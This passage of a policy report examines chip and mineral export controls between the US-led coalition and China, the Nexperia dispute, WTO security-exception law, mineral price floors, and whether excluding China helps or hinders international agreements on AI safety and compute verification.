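Critics think the controls sped up a competitor that would otherwise have grown slowly. Their view explains the H200 episode much better. A government that wanted as much compute as possible would not leave 600,000 chips in a Hong Kong warehouse. Beijing seems to have decided that American supply was too unreliable to build on, and three reversals in nine months of 2025 can only have strengthened that belief. The doubling of Chinese toolmakers' market share and the rise in patents also fit the critics' view. The controls forced Chinese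 fabs to risk their output on untried local machines, which they had little reason to do before, and local suppliers gained income and experience as a result.

This argument doesn't explain why China's etching tools are close to good enough but its lithography machines aren't. China has had at least as strong a motive to replace ASML as to replace the American makers of etching tools, and has had it since 2019. A strong motive evidently isn't enough when the technology takes 10 or 15 years to master. The argument also doesn't fit the timing, since China's chip fund and its purchases of foreign tools were growing before the country-wide controls began.

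Both accounts can therefore be right about different goods. The controls have delayed China in goods that take a decade to replace, and its extra effort has not yet made up for that delay. When a substitute was within reach, as with etching tools and mid-range AI chips, the controls helped Chinese suppliers win customers from foreign companies. Finished AI chips are the disputed case. Huawei sells one that Chinese developers will use, but its supply has relied on foreign dies and memory acquired before the rules blocked such purchases. The number Huawei can make once those stocks run out would be better evidence than any market share reported so far.

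## How have excluded countries answered, in trade and in law?

Chinese companies have responded to the controls by stockpiling foreign chips and tools and by building their own. China's government has also restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers elsewhere need, which led the United States to make concessions within months. In December 2022 it challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the complaint has gone almost four years without a hearing. Russia responded on a smaller scale in 2022 by limiting exports of neon and similar gases, which deep ultraviolet (DUV) lasers need. It also asked to join China's WTO complaint that year, but the United States refused the request.

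### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Manufacturers use them in powerful magnets, lasers and the coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. China mines about 70% of the world's supply, by the US Geological Survey's count, and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025) gives a similar share for finished magnets.

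Refining is the stronger choke point because the ore contains many of these metals mixed together. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and passes the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each separating the metals slightly more. If other countries mine 30% of the supply but refine less than 10%, at least two-thirds of what they mine must be refined in China. For years the Mountain Pass mine in California sent most of its ore concentrate to China for this reason.

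Gallium and germanium, which are used in radio and power chips and fibre-optic equipment, are rarely mined on their own. Alumina refineries recover gallium as a by-product, and germanium comes mostly from zinc smelters and coal ash. China makes about 99% of new gallium. The US Geological Survey estimates China's share of germanium at closer to 60%, well below the Stimson Center's claim that China produces "almost all" of both metals.

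China dominates the gallium supply more because the market is small than because its technology is secret. American industry uses about 19 tonnes a year, which would cost $11 million at $600 a kilogram, roughly the European price at the end of 2024. Few investors will build a plant for such a small market when a Chinese rival can undercut it. Chinese rare earths are harder to replace, because separating them takes experience and China has banned exports of the technology since December 2023.

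### From licences to claims on foreign goods

China announced its first controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its rule on immersion DUV machines. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, describes that ban as express retaliation for the chip controls. Skillings (2026), a mining news site, reports that the truce of November 2025 left several later controls untouched.

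| Start or announcement | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2023 | Licences for graphite; ban on exporting rare-earth refining technology | In force |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
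| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | In force |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, related technology and some foreign-made goods | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 rare-earth export rules were the most ambitious. They covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, as well as products that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China copied both American methods of controlling goods made abroad, the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule.

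China's threshold of 0.1% was far below the ordinary American one of 25%. A $4 million etching tool would have needed Beijing's permission if it contained $4,000 of Chinese rare earths, whereas the US rule allows up to $1 million of controlled American parts. Only the MATCH bill's zero threshold would be stricter.

Chinese officials would have reviewed, case by case, any materials for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory, or AI with possible military uses. A Dutch company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a machine to a fab in Taiwan. The law firm Jones Day (2025) points out that the package also extended limits to companies owned by listed firms, much like the American affiliates rule.

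China could enforce the rules without inspectors in Dutch factories by refusing the next shipment to a company that broke them. Chinese officials would also learn from licence applications who uses each metal and for what, a risk that Shaping Tomorrow's *Suspended, Not Dismantled* (2026) emphasises. Farrell and Newman would call this a panopticon effect.

### A truce in two-month steps

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea before most of the October rules took effect. China paused them for a year, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule and dropped plans for a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Fortune (2025). China separately paused its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States.

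China's commerce ministry extended the pause on the October rules by two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it would have ended. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says the ministry gave no other details. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use items export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry then extended the pause on the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. The American affiliates rule is due to return on 10 January, the same day as the October rules, so each government can threaten to restore its measure if the other does.

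China has kept licensing exports of the seven rare earths throughout the truce, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat. It has also strengthened enforcement. Shaping Tomorrow reports that since July 2026 the government has paid for tips about illegal mineral exports, and that people can report anyone who accepts a foreign government's end-use check without permission. A Chinese company that let in an American inspector without permission could therefore get into trouble at home. China has also used lists against US allies. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods.

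### What happened to prices and production

The April 2025 licensing requirements caused the clearest disruption. China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, largely because officials were slow to issue permits. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki halted production of its Swift car. By August, exports were above the previous year's level.

Prices outside China rose steeply. In Europe dysprosium roughly tripled within a month, to about $850 a kilogram, and yttrium oxide rose from about $6 at the start of 2025 to $270 in November. But as with spare parts for a fab, supply matters more than price. A missing magnet stops a car assembly line, while the dysprosium increase adds about $28 to the cost of a car if its magnets contain 50 grams of the metal.

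Even the threat of a control can interrupt trade. The research firm Project Blue found that the October rules delayed shipments before they took effect, partly because exporters did not know which licences they would need.

China also struggles to stop banned goods from reaching the United States through other countries. Reuters reported that in the five months after the December 2024 ban, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country had been a major supplier. The ban still raised prices, and a complete cutoff would do more harm. In 2024, the US Geological Survey used a model to estimate that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That is small compared with a year's spending on AI data centres.

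A dispute between two allies provides better evidence on long-term effects. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Jaffe cites research by Makioka and Zhang that found this trade fell drastically, while South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose. The researchers think Korean firms moved some production to China, where they could get the chemicals more easily. If China's rare earth controls had a similar effect, they would bring factories to China as well as punish rivals.

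### Nexperia and the trade in common chips

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, many of them for cars. It made wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

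The United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of Nexperia, on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would remain subject to US controls unless it replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separated itself further from Wingtech. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) writes that Zhang declined to resign. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions under the Goods Availability Act, which it had never before used in a technology case. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang. Dutch officials said they acted because of failings in how the company was run, so it is unclear how much the American pressure mattered.

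China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Feng and Perez's *A timeline of the Sino-Dutch row over the control of chipmaker Nexperia* explains that carmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States were exposed, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico. In November China allowed exports to resume and the Dutch government suspended its order. By then, however, the company had split in two, because headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and the Chinese subsidiary no longer followed instructions from headquarters.

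Each half has begun to replace what the other supplied. The Chinese half started looking for local wafers in late 2025, and its head told Yicai that trial production began in July and August 2026. The European half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. If the Chinese account is accurate, it took less than a year to begin making substitutes for these simple chips. ASML expected EUV machines to take a decade or more. A country that cuts off common chips can do great damage in the first weeks, but its leverage soon declines.

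The legal dispute has outlasted the shortage. A Chinese court froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets, and Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech is seeking up to $8 billion through international arbitration, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

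On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere while court-appointed officials look for investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million, and that the officials had proposed leaving it Nexperia's Chinese plants and giving outsiders control of the rest. It calls this "expropriation", according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide Nexperia.

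### Supply agreements and minimum prices

Governments that depend on Chinese minerals have responded by financing other suppliers. Japan has done this the longest. After China restricted Japan's rare-earth supply in 2010, Japan invested in the Australian miner Lynas, and Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to 60%. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed on mineral projects worth $8.5 billion, including a plan to recover gallium at an Australian alumina refinery.

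Some of the newer deals also guarantee a minimum price. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. At a Hudson Institute event in January 2026, Jacob Helberg said Pax Silica's partners were discussing preferential access for minerals and ways to stop dumping. He also suggested that members could cap their dependence and lower the caps over time.

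At a meeting of more than 50 governments in February 2026, Vice President JD Vance proposed a preferential trading zone for critical minerals. Members would set a reference price for each stage of production, and adjustable tariffs would keep imports from undercutting it. The United States also agreed to explore minimum prices with the EU, Japan and Mexico. These were plans for negotiation and did not fix the price of any mineral.

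To see how a price floor works, suppose a new refinery produces 1,000 tonnes of metal a year at a cost of $100 a kilogram, while Chinese metal sells for $60. The refinery would lose $40 million a year and close. Even if the Chinese price is $110 today, investors may refuse to build the refinery, because Chinese suppliers could cut the price once it opened and raise the price again after it failed.

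Suppose the group guarantees $110, and its manufacturers use 5,000 tonnes a year, including 4,000 imported from China. There are two main ways to pay for the guarantee.

| | Government tops up the refinery's price | Tariff raises imports to $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Price manufacturers pay | $60 | $110 |
| Extra cost to manufacturers | None | $250 million |
| Effect on public budgets | $50 million spent | $200 million in tariff revenue |
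| Extra income for the refinery | $50 million | $50 million |

In both cases the members together pay the refinery $50 million more than the metal would have cost from China. Taxpayers bear that cost under a top-up, and it rises to $70 million if the Chinese price falls to $40. With a tariff, manufacturers bear it, and their governments collect most of the money. A magnet maker inside the group would also pay $110 for metal that a rival outside could buy for $60. To protect it, members would need tariffs on magnets as well, and then perhaps on motors.

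The extra money buys the group a fifth of its supply from a source China can't cut off. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely a cutoff is and which factories would get the metal first.

### What trade law allows

Chip controls and a mineral group's higher tariffs on outsiders both discriminate among countries, which the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids. Under Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, a government that gives any member an advantage in importing or exporting a product must give it to every other member. Article XI bars most limits on exports other than taxes and duties.

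Article XXI's security exception lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. The two relevant here are trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military and "war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments avoided testing this exception for decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing licences for exports to eastern Europe, and warned that almost anything could count as having "war potential". CoCom went on to coordinate controls of this kind. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one without deciding whether the controls broke Article I. Jaffe finds that no WTO panel, the small group of experts that hears a case, has decided that question since.

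Panels have examined the security exception several times since 2019. The first case concerned Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia and the United States argued that a panel could not review a government's view of its own security. The panel disagreed in part, ruling that a government may largely judge for itself what it needs to do, but that a panel can decide whether there really is a war or emergency and whether the measure is plausibly connected to the security interest. Russia won on the facts because of the conflict with Ukraine.

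In a 2020 case about television piracy, Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster failed the plausibility test. The United States lost in 2022 over its steel and aluminium tariffs, and again over a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The Hong Kong panel said an emergency had to involve a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

### China's complaint about chip controls

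China alleges that the American chip controls break Articles I and XI of the GATT and several other WTO rules. It argues that the United States uses security as a pretext to keep its economic and technological lead, restricts civilian goods, and forces other countries to do the same. The United States replies that national security is a political matter the WTO cannot resolve.

Jaffe calls the case "a surprisingly close call". The United States might struggle to prove an emergency, but it could argue that selling the chips indirectly supplies China's military, which reportedly obtained Nvidia processors despite the controls. No panel has ruled on how direct that connection must be. Jake Sullivan's stated aim of the largest possible lead could weaken the argument because it sounds partly economic. So could the H200 approvals, which included companies on the Pentagon's military list.

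The dispute may never reach a ruling. China has revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but USTR's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and shows no panel. Even a Chinese victory might achieve little, because the losing government can appeal to a body that has no judges. The United States blocks their appointment and was still opposing it in April 2026 (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)). An appeal to that body left the Hong Kong case unresolved, according to Trade Law Daily (2024).

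China also has reason to be careful about arguing for a narrow reading of the security exception in Article XXI. That reading would help it challenge the chip rules, but it would also make its own controls on mineral exports harder to defend. In 2014 China lost a WTO case that the United States, the EU and Japan had brought against its limits on rare-earth exports. It didn't invoke the security exception then, but it would probably need to do so to defend its present controls.

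The United States wants to end such cases. In March 2026 it proposed that a panel should only note a government's claim of essential security. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with a December 2024 proposal that would still have let the affected country seek a rebalancing of trade benefits without proving that anyone had broken the rules. The newer text does not mention that remedy.

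The Office of the US Trade Representative has also called the most-favoured-nation rule "unsuitable for this era" (USTR, 2025). According to a letter of reply on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025), Congress had written the WTO's basic principles into US law and the office could not change the American position alone. Policy Interns (2026) reports that little came of the American proposals at the WTO's March 2026 ministerial meeting.

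For now, members of a mineral group with common tariffs would have to rely on either a full free-trade agreement, which the GATT permits, or the security exception. They could try to add a special agreement to the WTO's rules, but that requires consensus, so China could block it. Country Guide's *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows* reports that Washington has complained about this obstacle and warned that it could drive countries to make deals elsewhere.

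### Beijing's case and the coalition's reply

Chinese objections to exclusive groups go beyond trade law. Liu Chang, spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, told Chow in July 2026 that supply chains result from the market and the choices of businesses, so disrupting them serves nobody. Science and Technology Daily argues that AI governance concerns all of humanity and that a few countries should not define it. China has made the same point by organising a rival AI body open to more countries.

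Beijing presents its own controls as a lawful response. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Global Times that the controls protect national security and give companies clear signals about future supply. But the October 2025 rules are hard to reconcile with China's WTO complaint, because China used them to claim the same kind of authority over foreign companies that it condemns in the complaint. An export ban that officials renew or lift every two months also makes it hard for companies to plan.

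Helberg answered at the Hudson Institute that Pax Silica is "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". On this view, the members are protecting themselves after Chinese export controls exposed how fragile their supply chains were. He also accused a country he did not name of flooding markets to push down prices whenever competitors appeared.

This reply is persuasive for refineries, stockpiles and price floors, which make the members safer and take only some sales from China. It doesn't work for bans on chips and chipmaking tools, which are meant to hold China back. American officials defend the bans as security measures, but China faces both kinds of policy at once, from largely the same governments, and has little reason to treat them separately.

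## Does exclusion help or hinder a wider agreement on AI?

Many people who fear the effects of advanced AI want governments to agree on how to test it or on limits to how fast it develops. Such an agreement would need to include China, the main country that the chip coalitions exclude. Supporters of chip controls think the controls gain time and give the coalition something to offer in negotiations. Critics think the controls make China compete harder and push it to build a chip industry that outsiders can't monitor.

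### The case that exclusion helps

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, holds the best-known version of this view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies keep chips and chipmaking tools from their rivals, build powerful AI first, and share the benefits with countries that support them. Under this plan, even the rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), adds that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully.

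*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) mathematically models the link between a lead and safety. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The fastest team wins, and its *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

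Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The follower then expects about *s* − *d* from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, so it does not try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If controls double the lead and change nothing else, it can maintain complete safety. But if they raise the lead only to 0.4 and also raise enmity to 1, the level it can maintain falls to 0.4. In this model, exclusion makes AI safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

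The model treats the leader as a single team, but several American companies are competing at the frontier. Export controls lengthen their lead over China but not over each other, so they can use the extra time for safety only if they slow down together or their government makes them. There is some sign that companies are willing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). But the US government, which controls the exports, has shown little interest in requiring caution. President Trump warned in November that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

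Supporters also expect chips to be easier to count when few owners hold them, which follows from Sastry, Heim and colleagues' argument for governing compute. This is true of chips that coalition companies sell openly, but a ban makes the chips that still reach a rival harder to count, even as it reduces their number. Congress could publish the number of AI chips approved for China because exporters had applied for licences, whereas nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled ones.

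Governments in the Gulf and Malaysia accepted conditions to get American chips, which gives some support to the hope of trading access for limits. That approach has had no real test with China. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September, so the controls have bargaining value. But Washington has used that value for other purposes. It gave up its limits on chip-design software to get rare-earth magnets, and it licensed the H200 in return for a share of the revenue. Neither deal required China to test its AI models or limit their development.

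### The case that exclusion hinders

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, responds to Amodei. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of the AI it built. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to do the same.

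Tegmark's argument counts against racing more than against chip controls. A government could withhold chips from a rival and still make its own companies go slowly. But politicians usually defend the controls as a way to win the race, which gives a rival good reason to speed up.

Some governments outside the coalition distrust its motives. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation China set up in July, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. At the same meeting Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, said control by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. The wider access he favours would help more people defend themselves, but it would also mean more developers to monitor under any agreement.

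The United States has reached agreements on weapons with rivals while restricting their access to technology, which weakens the claim that exclusion destroys the trust an agreement needs. It signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missiles in 1972 and another eliminating a class of them in 1987, while CoCom was restricting Soviet access to Western technology. The 1987 treaty also let each side inspect the other's sites. In November 2024, two years after the country-wide chip controls on China began, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

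The missile treaties, however, did not limit the goods that CoCom controlled, and neither side needed the other's suppliers to count missiles. An agreement on compute would limit the same chips that the coalition withholds. China could reasonably fear that a count of its data centres would help Washington choose what to control next.

The critics' strongest argument is that exclusion could lead to a second supply chain. Foreign companies know how many chips they have made and can update the chips' firmware, but they have no such records of Huawei's chips and no way to disable them. This weakens a coalition that wants to impose limits on China. It is less of an obstacle to an agreement with China, whose government could order its chipmakers to open their records.

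### What the United States and China discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in the first 11 months of 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the two countries as taking a more pragmatic approach to AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

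In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text on the talks, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And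 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not drift toward global governance, according to Stan. Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Yet by late October the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

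That meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the meeting, and its rule on rented compute took effect the day the presidents met.

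*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for humans to keep control of the technology, while Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

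Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US government said the two leaders agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A fourth meeting may follow at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

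The year's talks show that the two governments can discuss AI risks while one restricts the other's access to chips. They are weak evidence that a serious agreement is possible despite exclusion, because nothing agreed so far requires either country to reveal how many chips it has or to give up a training run. None of the announced results linked chip access to limits on AI.

### When bargaining power peaks

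A coalition that wants to trade chip access for limits on AI has to do so while the excluded country still values that access. In the illustration below, the country wants 100 units of compute each year. It relies at first on old stock and chips that get past the controls, and later mostly on its own factories. The coalition could offer to supply whatever these sources don't cover.

If the coalition filled the shortfall, its companies would have made every chip except those from the target's factories. The "countable" column gives these companies' share of the total. Multiplying this share by the shortfall gives a rough index of bargaining power.

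| Year of the control | Old stock and leaks | Target's own factories | Shortfall | Countable after a deal | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 85% | 26 |
| 3 | 35 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 65% | 33 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 6 | 5 | 65 | 30 | 35% | 11 |
| 7 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The target's compute shortage is worst in year 4, but the coalition's bargaining power peaks in year 3, because the target's own chips are already making a deal harder to verify. A coalition that waits until the shortage is worst will therefore have less bargaining power than it had a year earlier. In year 7 the target's shortage is still twice as large as in year 1, but the coalition has less than half the bargaining power it had in year 1.

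The timing depends on how quickly the target can replace the controlled goods, so the peak would come later for lithography machines than for finished chips. Inspections could also delay the peak, because if the target let inspectors count the output of its own factories, bargaining power would follow the shortfall and peak in year 4. Nobody can say with confidence which row China is in, because neither its stock of foreign chips nor its own output is public.

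A shortage also doesn't guarantee that the target country wants what the coalition offers, as China's reluctance to accept the H200 shows. China would probably value chipmaking tools or high-bandwidth memory more, but these would increase its own production and so reduce the coalition's bargaining power faster.

The bills before Congress would make it harder to trade away the controls in exchange for an agreement on AI. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily stop a president from offering Blackwell chips to China. Under the April text of the MATCH Act, China could escape the control on a tool by making a comparable tool, but not by accepting limits on AI.

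### Agreements that would include rivals

Amodei told the Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system, as Roytburg describes. Starting small avoids the problem of counting chips but does little to slow an AI race.

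Other proposals would limit compute directly. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could check a rule on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep a log of how they trained it. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and test whether the saved records matched the log. They would also need to track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

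The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and members would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach that limit, so a hidden cluster just below the threshold would pose little risk.

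Under a looser agreement that let countries keep large data centres, inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors missed 5% of them, the missing 50,000 could be enough to train a frontier model. With ten million chips, missing 0.5% would leave the same number uncounted. This is another reason an agreement gets harder the longer governments wait.

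Counting chips without limiting them could do harm. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

Any agreement based on compute would need help from the existing supply-chain coalitions:

- Production records: TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers know how many chips they have sold, which would give inspectors a total to compare with declared data centres.
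- Knowledge of Chinese fabs: toolmakers know what equipment they have delivered, but the same machines make phone chips. Sales of high-bandwidth memory would give a tighter limit on the number of AI chips.
- Keys and firmware: coalition companies could add location checks to their own chips, but Huawei would have to do the same for its chips.
- Controls on countries that stay out: without these, a company could move its chips to a country that had not signed.

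The coalition would also have to keep any promise made on its behalf. Washington can't offer China a Dutch lithography machine unless the Dutch government agrees to license it. If China then broke the agreement, Washington would again need the Dutch government to stop further sales and servicing.
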